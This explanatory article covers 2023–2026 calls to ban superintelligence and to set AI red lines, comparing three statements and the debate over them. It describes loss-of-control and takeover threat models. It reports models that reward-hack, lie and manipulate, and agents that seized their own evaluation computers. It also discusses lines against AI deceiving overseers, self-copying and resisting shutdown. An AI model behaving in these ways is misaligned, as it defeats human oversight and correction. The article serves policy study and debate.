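# Calls to prohibit superintelligence and narrower red lines for frontier AI

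## The three statements and what each asks for

Since 2023, groups of scientists, campaigners and public figures have asked governments to limit advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in ways that go further than ordinary product regulation. Some proposals would ban building AI that outperforms people at most mental work until certain conditions are met. Others would ban only specific uses or capabilities of AI and leave the rest of the technology alone.

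Much of the debate refers to three short texts. A group of Chinese and Western scientists signed the Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence in Beijing in March 2024. The Global Call for AI Red Lines followed in September 2025, and the Statement on Superintelligence in October.

### Frontier AI, superintelligence, pauses and red lines

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was a frontier model then but is far behind the frontier now.

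Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), means AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. It goes beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the news agency AFP describes in *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) as the stage where AI would match all human intellectual capabilities. AFP reports that most major developers are striving for AGI, and even for superintelligence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September 2025 that superintelligence could arrive within five years.

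A conditional prohibition is a ban that stays in force until stated conditions hold. People often confuse it with a pause, or moratorium, which temporarily halts training or deployment of models above some threshold. A pause stops work on the largest current models immediately, usually for a fixed period. A conditional prohibition of superintelligence need not stop any current project, because it applies to a kind of system that developers have not yet built, but it has no end date and would be permanent if the conditions never held.

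A red line is a specific AI use or behaviour that is off limits in all circumstances. Use red lines restrict what people do with AI. For example, no government may hand nuclear launch decisions to an AI system. Behaviour red lines restrict what the system itself does or is able to do, and a common one is that no AI may copy itself without permission. Whoever puts a system to a forbidden use is responsible for crossing a use red line, whereas the developer is responsible for building a system that can't or won't cross a behaviour red line.

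A system can violate a red line without violating a superintelligence ban, and vice versa. A fairly weak chatbot that passes itself off as a person would cross a line against impersonating humans. A system that outperforms everybody at most tasks might not cross any line on an agreed list, if the list didn't cover anything it did.

### The open letters of 2023

Two earlier letters form the background. In March 2023, a week after the release of GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns against the dangers of AI, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" if the laboratories would not agree quickly. The request did not cover AI research in general or products already on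 the market, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023). More than 1,100 people had signed when Fortune (2023) covered the letter on 29 March, and the total later passed 30,000. When the six months ended in September, the institute published *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI Development* (2023). The second letter came on 30 May 2023, when another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which reads "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune (2023) put the number of signatories at over 300. They included Altman and the heads of two rival laboratories, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and the sentence committed none of them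 to any policy.

### The Beijing statement, March 2024

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings at which leading scientists from China, the West and elsewhere try to agree on joint texts about the risks of AI. Four people convened the first, near Oxford in October 2023: Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Safe AI Forum, then a project of the research organisation FAR.AI, and the Beijing Academy of AI hosted the second in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. According to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the scientists drafted their text on the first day and took it to senior Chinese officials and company heads on the second. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", by the organisers' own account.

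IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes "red lines in AI development as an international coordination mechanism". Its five lines cover autonomous replication or improvement, power seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and deception about a system's likelihood or ability to cross the other four. All five are behaviour red lines. Under the first, for example, no system should be "able to copy or improve itself" unless people explicitly approve and help.

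The word "able" makes that line stricter than it looks, since a system that could copy itself would cross it even if it never made a copy. The lines on cyberattacks and deception also restrict what a system is able to do, whereas the one on power seeking restricts only what it actually does. The phrase about human approval loosens the line, since it allows copying or improvement that people approve and help with.

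Governments would do most of the work. The signatories wanted countries to immediately register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds. A threshold could be an amount of compute, meaning the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, or a level of capability measured by tests. National regulators would then adopt common requirements, and a country whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to global markets. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems won't cross the red lines, through testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof. The signatories also asked developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

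The text contains no condition for lifting the red lines and no deadline for agreement, although its signatories wanted measurement methods ready before any system came near a line. The list is open-ended only in that the signatories called it "non-exhaustive" and promised to add to it.

Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation, counted 24 signatories to the Beijing text in its newsletter, AI Safety in China; the series' own site, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, now lists 25. They included a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs, people from the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and ByteDance, and Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner. Concordia pointed out that the statement is not binding, so it did not commit the companies to anything.

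The series has since continued with meetings in Venice in September 2024, Shanghai in July 2025 and London in 2026. The Shanghai participants returned to the theme, calling for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" and an international body to coordinate on standards and checking. The London text is mostly about AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*.

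### The Global Call, September 2025

The Beijing signatories were nearly all AI scientists, executives or specialists in AI governance. The organisers of the Global Call wanted a wider range of signatories and addressed it to diplomats. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace laureate, announced it on 22 September 2025 at the United Nations' 80th anniversary meeting. The launch release, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), lists the organisers as the French Center for AI Safety in Paris, The Future Society, and Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.

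The signatories want governments to settle on a shared set of red lines before 2026 is over, and to make sure that the lines are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". At launch the organisers counted more than 200 prominent individuals and 70 organisations. By July 2026 the campaign's site, Global Call for AI Red Lines, listed over 300 individuals and over 90 organisations. Eleven of the individuals are former heads of state or ministers. Some senior staff at the large laboratories also signed as individuals, and Transformer covered the call under the headline *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*.

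The signatories have not agreed on any particular red line. The organisers define red lines as prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". They offer ten examples, six on uses (nuclear command and control, lethal autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and so on) and four on behaviours, among them self-replication, for which they cite agreement between Chinese and American scientists. But they add that the campaign "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines", and that scientists and diplomats will have to work out the definitions in talks. Someone concerned only about lethal autonomous weapons and someone concerned only about AI escaping human control can both sign in good conscience. The number of signatories is therefore decent evidence that many eminent people think some red lines should exist, but poor evidence of support for any particular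 one.

Read literally, the call is for a working agreement, with enforcement, by 31 December 2026. The organisers' own list of next steps is more modest. By the end of 2026, they envisage either a UN General Assembly resolution inviting treaty negotiations or a joint statement by willing states launching them.

The organisers envision enforcement through a treaty, national regulators who license advanced systems and punish violations, and an international technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. They set no condition for lifting the red lines, as one would expect from the definition. Anything not on the eventual list stays legal, and the organisers recommend red lines partly on the ground that they allow "safe innovation to continue".

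### The Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025

The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, also organised this text. It launched on 22 October 2025, but the institute's website gives two wrong dates. The launch release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (Hardin, 2026), announces a launch "today" but has a publication date of 27 March 2026. The institute's list of open letters gives 22 September 2025, the day the Global Call came out. AFP and Bloomberg both covered the launch on 22 October, Bloomberg in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). AFP also reported that the red-lines letter had appeared a month earlier.

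The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is one sentence, preceded by a paragraph of context. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would stay in force until scientists broadly agree that developers can build such a system safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it.

The sentence has no addressee or deadline, and it doesn't mention governments, the United Nations or the companies. It also doesn't specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, or how much public support would count as strong. The vagueness seems to have been deliberate. The stated aim is to create "common knowledge" that many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, meaning that each of them knows the others oppose it too. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that critics,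 including the policy writer Dean Ball, objected that the statement didn't explain how a moratorium would work, and that defenders answered that agreeing on the aim leads people to work out the details.

The context paragraph defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The launch release sets a clearly lower bar, since it omits "significantly" and requires AI to outperform all humans at only "most" cognitive tasks. A system that beat everyone at research, programming and persuasion but remained poor at some large class of everyday judgements might meet the second definition but not the first.

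The ban would leave everything short of superintelligence legal. In its release, the institute refers to "controllable AI tools" for problems in health, energy and education. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI as thezvi, places the text between the two letters of 2023 because it prescribes more than the sentence about extinction but does not call for a pause now. He signed this statement but had refused to sign the pause letter. In his view, anyone who thinks superintelligence is many years off should expect the ban to have almost no downside in the meantime.

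Signatories don't all mean the same thing by the statement, though. Russell said at the launch that "this is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and AI researcher who is the institute's president, said in the same release that experts "want to ban it". Bengio spoke of what people must do to "safely advance toward superintelligence", which treats the conditions as steps toward building it. The actor Stephen Fry saw no need to pursue superintelligence, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari called it "completely unnecessary". Bengio and Russell treat the conditions as the substance of the proposal, while Fry and Harari would apparently lose nothing if nobody ever met them. People with either view can sign the statement, much as people with different red lines in mind can sign the Global Call.

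AFP counted more than 700 signatories on the first day. Mowshowitz saw 32,214 names a little later, and the Center for AI Safety soon afterwards gave a figure above 50,000. The institute has since published a total of 71,390 on the statement's own site, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, and one of 134,015 on its list of open letters in the summer of 2026. The lower figure may be older. Most signatories are members of the public, who could sign online, so these totals aren't comparable with the Global Call's, which covers only people and organisations "of significant standing or achievement" whose names the organisers have reviewed.

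### The texts side by side

| | Beijing statement (10–11 March 2024) | Global Call (22 September 2025) | Statement on Superintelligence (22 October 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is forbidden | AI that replicates or improves itself without human approval, seeks undue power, helps build weapons of mass destruction, carries out serious cyberattacks alone, or deceives its overseers about these | Uses and behaviours that governments have still to choose; ten examples, none of them endorsed | Development of superintelligence |
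| Who must act | Governments, through registration, common rules and audits; developers, who carry the burden of proof | Governments, by international agreement | Nobody named |
| By when | No date; registration "immediately" | End of 2026 | No date |
| What stays legal | AI that developers can show will not cross the lines | AI outside the agreed lines | All AI short of superintelligence |
| Condition for lifting | None | None | Scientific consensus on safety and control, plus strong public support |

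The least obvious difference, shown in the bottom row, is that the narrower proposals are permanent, while the proposed ban on superintelligence could be lifted, at least on paper.

### People who signed more than one

The three texts share many signatories and are not the platforms of rival camps. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed all three. At least 13 of the 25 Beijing signatories, including Yao and Zhang, also signed the Global Call. Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, signed both of the 2025 texts, as did Harari, Fry and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Tegmark signed the Global Call and heads the institute behind the Statement on Superintelligence. He had also signed the text of the first IDAIS meeting, in 2023, but not the Beijing one.

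Some of the people who have campaigned hardest for a halt or a ban also signed the Global Call for red lines. Its individual signatories include Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Holly Elmore of PauseAI US. Anthony Aguirre and Jaan Tallinn, two co-founders of the Future of Life Institute, also signed it, a month before the institute launched its own statement.

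The overlap in signatories is good evidence that supporters of prohibition also accept red lines, but weaker evidence that supporters of red lines, as a group, would accept a prohibition. Someone who wants superintelligence banned can sign the Global Call without compromise, because its text rules out no further limits and they would welcome a treaty on self-replication anyway. Signing the Statement on Superintelligence would commit someone who thinks a few firm red lines are sufficient to much more than they support.

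## The case for prohibiting superintelligence

The Statement on Superintelligence gives no reasons for the ban it proposes, but supporters of a ban have published theirs. Andrea Miotti is the most active of them. He is the founder and chief executive of ControlAI, a non-profit that presses politicians in Britain and the United States for a prohibition. Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, has written on why people would fail to control a superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) hold the bleakest view, as the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shows. The former British ministers Lord Hunt and Lord Browne have argued for a ban on security grounds.

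The argument they share, most fully set out in Miotti's June 2026 essay in the magazine *Persuasion*, runs like this:

1. Nobody knows how to control AI systems far more capable than people, and no method is in sight.
2. An uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger every country, wherever somebody built it.
3. No single developer or country can remove the danger by stopping, because its rivals would carry on.
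4. Once somebody is on the verge of building a superintelligence, it will probably be too late to intervene.

Therefore governments should forbid the development of superintelligence everywhere, before anyone reaches it.

Proponents don't always spell it out, but the case for prohibition depends on the claim that governments can't wait until a dangerous system is nearly ready and stop it then.

### Why they expect people to lose control

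Miotti argues that engineers "grow" AI systems from huge amounts of data instead of writing them line by line like ordinary software, and that the makers can't read how the resulting systems work. In *The AI Ban We Need* (Time, 2025), he cites an admission by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that people understand about 3% of how the systems work. Developers can test what a system does, but they can't look inside and confirm what it would do in a situation nobody tested.

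That isn't enough to establish the premise, because people manage many things they don't understand, including each other. The argument also needs a claim about the gap in ability, which Aguirre makes in *Control Inversion*. By his definition, people have meaningful control of a system if they can understand it, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He argues that they would lose this control over a superintelligence even if much went right. Overseers who disagreed with it would be competing with a faster opponent that was better at strategy. If it agreed with them completely, it would still think too fast and in too much depth for them to supervise it meaningfully. Its developers, who are competing with one another, would also have commercial reasons to delegate more and more decisions to it.

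Aguirre compares the overseers to a chief executive whose company goes through fifty days in what feels to her like one. By the time she has read a report, her staff have acted on it and changed their minds. Even if they were all loyal, she wouldn't be running the firm. Aguirre uses the example to challenge the hope that alignment, meaning research into giving AI the goals its makers intend, will solve the problem. Aguirre thinks alignment is different from control, and that achieving it would not give the overseers control.

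MIRI's researchers doubt that alignment would succeed. In *The Problem*, which Yudkowsky and Soares co-wrote, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that AI ability won't level off at the human level, that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, and that those goals would very likely be the wrong ones. They also expect AI to move quickly from human-level ability to superintelligence, and point out that in the board game Go, AI took a year to go from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. They conclude that extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence "with anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods". This leaves open that better methods could work.

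### Why one country or company can't solve it alone

Lord Browne, a former British defence secretary, sets out the international side of the argument in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI. He expects that a superintelligence, unlike a nuclear weapon, could improve itself, copy itself and resist being switched off. He argues that borders would therefore offer little protection and that no government would have an interest in a superintelligence's existence, including the one whose companies built the system.

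Whether governments have an interest in building superintelligence depends on whether they could control it. If a state could control a superintelligence, it would gain an enormous military advantage, and Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* (2026), concedes that major powers have a clear incentive to seek one. Aguirre answers that the winner of the race would not possess the system for long, if at all. Supporters of a ban also worry that, even if researchers solved alignment, people would have to trust someone to steer the system, a concern the podcast Clearer Thinking discussed with MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon.

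Hunt says that each company feels compelled to speed ahead because the others are doing so. He cites Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said at Davos in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries did the same. Miotti adds that a law would be needed even if a scientist worked out how to control superintelligence, because nothing else would stop another company from building one without using the solution.

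Miotti argues that governments should act now, while they can still see who is building frontier AI. They can see this because building it currently takes rare chips and data centres that use as much power as a small city. He expects governments to lose this ability, possibly within a few years, as algorithms improve and hardware gets smaller and more efficient. Other writers argue that governments shouldn't count on a frightening accident to prompt them to act. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* analyses possible accidents, such as AI-caused pandemics and attacks on infrastructure, and finds it quite plausible that none would lead to an adequate response. In September 2026, Miotti complained in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* of people who were waiting for "another warning shot".

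### Why pacing and narrow lines don't satisfy them

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for "pacing", or slowing frontier development without prohibiting superintelligence. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, replied that this "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". If superintelligence would cause extinction, slowing development would only delay it. Aguirre's *Statement* that month (2026) welcomed the calls for pacing but argued that the urgency required practical solutions.

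Miotti assumes in his reply that nobody would use the extra time well, but people who share most of his fears disagree. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July essay in which some of the most worried forecasters call for the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown". Companies in several countries would scale up "slowly and safely towards superintelligence" and open nearly everything except the models themselves to outside checks. For Miotti, that plan still ends with somebody building superintelligence, but the forecasters would say that it would be built later and more carefully, which is an improvement if care makes a difference.

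Advocates of prohibition object that many red lines apply too late. Some restrict how people use AI, but a ban on giving AI control of nuclear weapons doesn't help if the system no longer obeys anyone. Others restrict the AI's behaviour, but only a developer that knows how to control a superintelligence can promise that it won't copy itself or deceive its overseers, and advocates argue that nobody knows how. Amadori makes a similar point for ControlAI in *Alex Amadori's Shortform*, arguing that governments have to restrict development globally because limits on deployment leave companies free to build the system.

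ControlAI doesn't trust the companies to apply their own thresholds either. Bilge and Miotti (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that judged whether its models were too dangerous, shortly after saying that it couldn't rule out the most dangerous rating for cyberattack ability in one of them. If the report is right, it is a good reason to want outsiders to enforce thresholds, but not much of a reason to think thresholds couldn't work.

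Bans and red lines are also less distinct than this suggests. The Beijing scientists' red line against AI that can improve itself without human approval would block one of the most likely routes to superintelligence, if governments enforced it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines control as people's ability to get what they want, and on that definition humanity can lose some control to AI "far below the level of superintelligence". A ban on superintelligence alone would not prevent those losses, which may be part of why Miotti also signed the Global Call.

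### A ban until when?

Supporters of the statement disagree about whether the ban should be permanent. Russell said at the launch that he is asking only for adequate safety measures. Tegmark spoke of a ban, but the details of his proposal seem similar to Russell's. According to *Should We Ban Artificial Superintelligence?*, a second-hand account of his exchange with Dean Ball, he would not write a ban on superintelligence into law. Instead, he would require companies to show that their systems won't escape human control or help terrorists make bioweapons, much as drug companies have to show that a medicine is safe.

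Bengio would eventually allow superintelligence, but only under a very strict condition. In the launch release, Hardin quotes him as saying that scientists must first learn to design AI that is "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether through its own goals or through someone's misuse. Few technologies meet that standard, and a regulator who took it literally might never license a system, so Bengio's conditional ban could differ little from a permanent one in practice.

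MIRI also wants a ban that could end. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues in MIRI's technical governance team, contains a draft treaty that would postpone superintelligence until proper safeguards are in place, potentially for decades. Hunt's phrase is "for the foreseeable future".

Others think the conditions can never be met. *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, by Yampolskiy and a co-author, argues that the control problem can't be solved once AI can improve its own abilities. *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, argues that any safeguard will work only with some probability, and that a superintelligence would find and exploit any remaining weakness. Stephen Fry said at the launch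 that superintelligence would by definition be something people "could neither understand nor control". Under that definition, the safety condition could never be met.

The case that superintelligence can never be controlled is weaker than the case that nobody can control it now. Yampolskiy and his co-author present the first claim as their belief, and their comparison to an ant trying to control a football match doesn't prove anything about systems that people design. Aguirre, who is about as pessimistic as anyone, allows that a route to controlled superintelligence "might theoretically exist". He says developers would have to build systems with mathematically verifiable properties and expand those systems' abilities gradually and with extreme care, which would require an almost complete reversal of current priorities. He also says that *Control Inversion* doesn't advocate any particular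 policy.

This disagreement gives governments incompatible advice about research. If the ban is conditional, alignment and control research is the way to get it lifted, and governments should fund a great deal of it. The Scientific American piece treats the same research as harmful because it encourages companies to build while assuming that a solution will arrive in time.

Ball raises an objection that applies only to the conditional version. He asks how anyone could prove that superintelligence is safe without building it. According to Marketing AI Institute, he argues that the only way to meet the condition would be to create an approved institution to develop superintelligence, which would concentrate it in the hands of governments that already control armies and police. Browne's example suggests part of an answer. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some physicists feared that the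 explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they went ahead only after calculating that this was extremely unlikely. So it is possible to be justifiably confident about a device before building it. But those physicists had a good theory of the reaction they feared. Ball's question is still fair because AI researchers have no comparable theory of the systems they train.

### What is evidence and what is forecast

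The best-supported premise is that nobody can currently guarantee control of superintelligence. Paul Christiano may be the most useful witness on this point because he co-invented a standard method for training chatbots on human feedback and later ran safety at the US government's main AI agency. He now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, though he speaks only for himself. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he says that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He thinks no available fix is reliable.

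He also points to the hack of the company Hugging Face in summer 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their own evaluation. He thinks the agents went through almost every stage of an attempted AI takeover, with two important exceptions: they didn't come to see people as obstacles, and they had no ambition to take over completely. The incident shows that developers can temporarily lose control of present systems, but it is little evidence about whether they could control much stronger ones after years of work on the problem.

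The claim that no method is in sight is partly a forecast about research, and experts disagree about it. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts the computer scientist Boaz Barak's argument that people could stay in charge by using trustworthy AI systems to watch over less trustworthy ones. But Barak expects this to fail on the current path. Mowshowitz goes further, concluding that the laboratories have no real plan for keeping people in control and that the only good alternative is not to build superintelligence.

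No one has observed a superintelligence, so the danger to every country is a forecast. Estimates vary widely even among people who are worried. Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10–20%, as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports, while Christiano thinks a takeover would be about 50% likely if companies built AI as fast as they could. Some writers reject the scenario altogether. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti, traces it to science fiction, and the essay *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do* argues that even badly aligned systems would probably cooperate with people or avoid them. Scher and colleagues respond to doubts like these by asking what governments should do if the chance of extinction were "only" 10%. This is a good reply, because an unacceptably large risk would justify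 a ban even for people who don't share Yudkowsky's confidence.

The claim about competition describes what companies are doing now, and the evidence for it is decent. The claim about timing is much shakier, because it depends partly on how fast AI will come to improve itself. Aguirre expects the step from human-level AI to superintelligence to be quicker than most people assume. The economics blog Noahpinion, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), summarises an ongoing dispute over AI self-improvement. The investor Ramez Naam sees diminishing returns to AI research and no sign of acceleration. METR, a group that measures AI abilities, guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of a recent speed-up at Anthropic, but it relies on data that the company hasn't made public.

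### If control is hard but solvable

If researchers could learn to control superintelligence given enough time, most of the argument would still hold, but it would support a delay rather than a prohibition, and the main question would be how long the delay should last. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes only for himself, says that safety depends on progress in making AI safe, the ability to judge how risky a new system is, and the ability to hold back when necessary. He values restraint largely because it gives the other two time to catch up. For him, the hard questions are whether restraint is feasible and desirable in practice, especially between countries.

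Christiano favours slowing down for a similar reason. In Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano warns that if a laboratory produced a very powerful system and then held it back for safety, there is a good chance that somebody would steal the system or the techniques for building it. The value of a delay therefore depends on how secure the delaying laboratories are. This gives some support to the case for prohibition, because it favours a limit that applies early, before there is much to steal.

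Someone who thinks control is solvable might still prefer to prepare for a ban without imposing one. A commenter on *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* argues that an option to pause later sounds like hedging to people who expect the current path to end in extinction. The commenter adds that people who expect a good outcome with feasible precautions see the option as one of those precautions, and a ban now as a catastrophic loss of opportunity. How much opportunity would be lost depends on what the ban prohibits.

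### Would a ban forfeit the benefits?

Supporters answer that the useful parts of AI would remain legal. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader who signed the statement, wants people to "rapidly develop powerful AI tools" that help to cure diseases. Miotti says that ControlAI's draft American bill would let AI development for defence and competitiveness continue. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre suggests that the boundary might lie at systems that combine high capability, generality and autonomy at human level or above, which he worries would let AI replace people wholesale. Today's systems can be highly capable but narrow, general but dependent on constant human oversight, or autonomous within a limited area. Programs that predict the structure of proteins would stay on the safe side, because they are far better than any human at one task that matters for medicine but can do nothing else.

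Aguirre's boundary is stricter than the statement's because he also objects to human-level AGI, though his essay concedes that AGI would have some positive effects. MIRI's treaty is stricter still. MIRI promises to preserve access to "current, safe AI applications", which is much weaker than promising to permit the better tools of 2035. The answer to the objection therefore depends on whose ban it is, and people would give up much more under MIRI's than the statement's slogans imply.

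Even the mildest version would mean giving up some benefits. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, expects AI soon to become "the greatest contributor of progress across nearly every field". A system that did better science than every scientist in every field would be, or come very close to, what the statement would prohibit. If such a system would find cures that narrow tools can't, a ban would delay them, and people who might have been saved would die.

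Whether the delay is worth it depends on how much risk it removes. Suppose that building superintelligence now carries a 20% chance of extinction, Hinton's upper figure, and that waiting twenty years would cut it to 5%. If we count only people alive today and assume each has fifty years left, building now gives them an 80% chance of fifty better years, while waiting gives them twenty ordinary years for certain and then a 95% chance of thirty better ones. Waiting is better unless superintelligence would make each year of life at least about three-quarters better. Counting future generations strengthens the case for waiting, but a superintelligence that greatly lengthened lives could reverse the result.

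The calculation also assumes that the ban ends. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) thinks it wouldn't. wolajacy attributes progress in AI to steadily cheaper computing and a huge surge of investment that depends on momentum. In this view, a pause would probably scare investors away and bring on an "AI winter", after which restarting would be difficult. wolajacy writes that "if no one builds it, everyone dies", inverting the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

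This is a serious problem for anyone who defends the ban as temporary, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that companies can't stop racing. If the commercial pull of superintelligence is as strong as Hunt and Miotti say, investment should return once governments lift the ban. If it is as fragile as wolajacy says, the race may be easier to stop and harder to restart than supporters of a ban think.

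## The case for narrower red lines

Much of the disagreement over banning superintelligence is about forecasts, such as how soon anyone could build it and whether people could control it. Advocates of red lines think governments can agree on some limits without settling these questions. A minister who thinks superintelligence will never be built can still want a rule against AI that helps terrorists design a pathogen.

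### The five Beijing lines

The scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 wrote each of their five red lines in a sentence or two, and what counts as a breach depends on a few words.

IDAIS's red line on replication and improvement rules out systems that can copy or improve themselves without "explicit human approval and assistance". A system that could copy itself onto new servers unaided would cross the line even if a developer had told it to. The signatories also count the creation of "new AI systems of similar or greater abilities", so a system that could train its own successor unaided would cross the line, but one that could train only a much weaker model would not. They don't specify how much human help is enough, which matters because developers already use AI in their research.

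The red line on power seeking has the loosest wording. Under it, no system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence", but the signatories give no guidance on what counts as undue. A system that rents extra computing time to finish a task gains a little power, and whether that gain is undue presumably depends on how much it rented and who authorised it.

The weapons line forbids systems that "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction". Testers would have to compare what people can do with and without the system, so a chatbot that repeats facts from a textbook wouldn't cross the line. The result would also depend on who is tested, because "actors" covers both amateurs and government weapons laboratories, and an amateur might gain a great deal from advice that would teach a laboratory nothing. The sentence also covers violations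 of the biological and chemical weapons conventions, which forbid producing weapons, something the word "design" seems to leave out.

The line on cyberattacks covers systems able to "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm". The word "autonomously" excludes a system that only helps a human hacker, however much damage the hacker does. The harm threshold excludes small attacks and perhaps some spying, since it's unclear whether stolen secrets count as "equivalent harm".

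Finally, the line on deception rules out any system that can "consistently cause" its designers or regulators to misjudge how likely or able it is to cross one of the other four lines. An occasional false answer isn't a breach, and neither is lying to users or lying to designers about anything else. The wording doesn't require the system to intend the deception. This narrow line protects the other four, because testers can't trust a clean result on bioweapons from a system that can hide what it is able to do.

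The scientists returned to deception at their Shanghai meeting in July 2025. By then they believed that some existing systems showed the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Earlier IDAIS statements had mostly described such risks as future ones, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter issue on AI events in Shanghai that month. The signatories proposed much the same remedies as before. They wanted developers to evaluate and monitor advanced models. They also wanted verifiable red lines and more work on "safe-by-design" systems, which IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* describes as safe from their inception, without safety features added later.

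### The Global Call's ten examples

The examples on the site of Global Call for AI Red Lines cover much more ground. In July 2026 the organisers sorted them like this:

| Type | Subject | What the line would forbid |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Nuclear command | Letting AI make launch decisions or critical command-and-control decisions |
| Use | Lethal autonomous weapons | Using weapons that kill people without meaningful human control and clear human accountability |
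| Use | Mass surveillance | Using AI for mass surveillance or social scoring (rating citizens by their conduct) |
| Use | Impersonation | Deploying AI that makes users believe they are dealing with a person |
| Use | Children's safety | Using AI to generate child sexual abuse material or to manipulate minors |
| Use | Mass persuasion | Deploying AI more persuasive than human experts to manipulate large populations |
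| Behaviour | Cyberattacks | Releasing, without controls, AI agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure |
| Behaviour | Weapons of mass destruction | Deploying AI that helps people develop such weapons |
| Behaviour | Self-replication | Developing or deploying AI able to copy or significantly improve itself without explicit human authorisation |
| Behaviour | Termination | Developing AI that people can't shut down at once if they lose meaningful control of it |

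The organisers' behaviour lines overlap with the Beijing list, but the wording differs in ways that would matter in a treaty. The organisers would prohibit self-copying only when no human has authorised it, so a developer who ordered it and then stopped supervising the system would not be in breach. Their weapons line applies when a company deploys a dangerous system, and their cyberattack line when a company releases one without controls, so a company could build either system and keep it on its own computers without crossing those lines. Their lines on self-replication and termination apply earlier, during development. Unlike the Beijing list, theirs doesn't include power seeking or the deception of designers.

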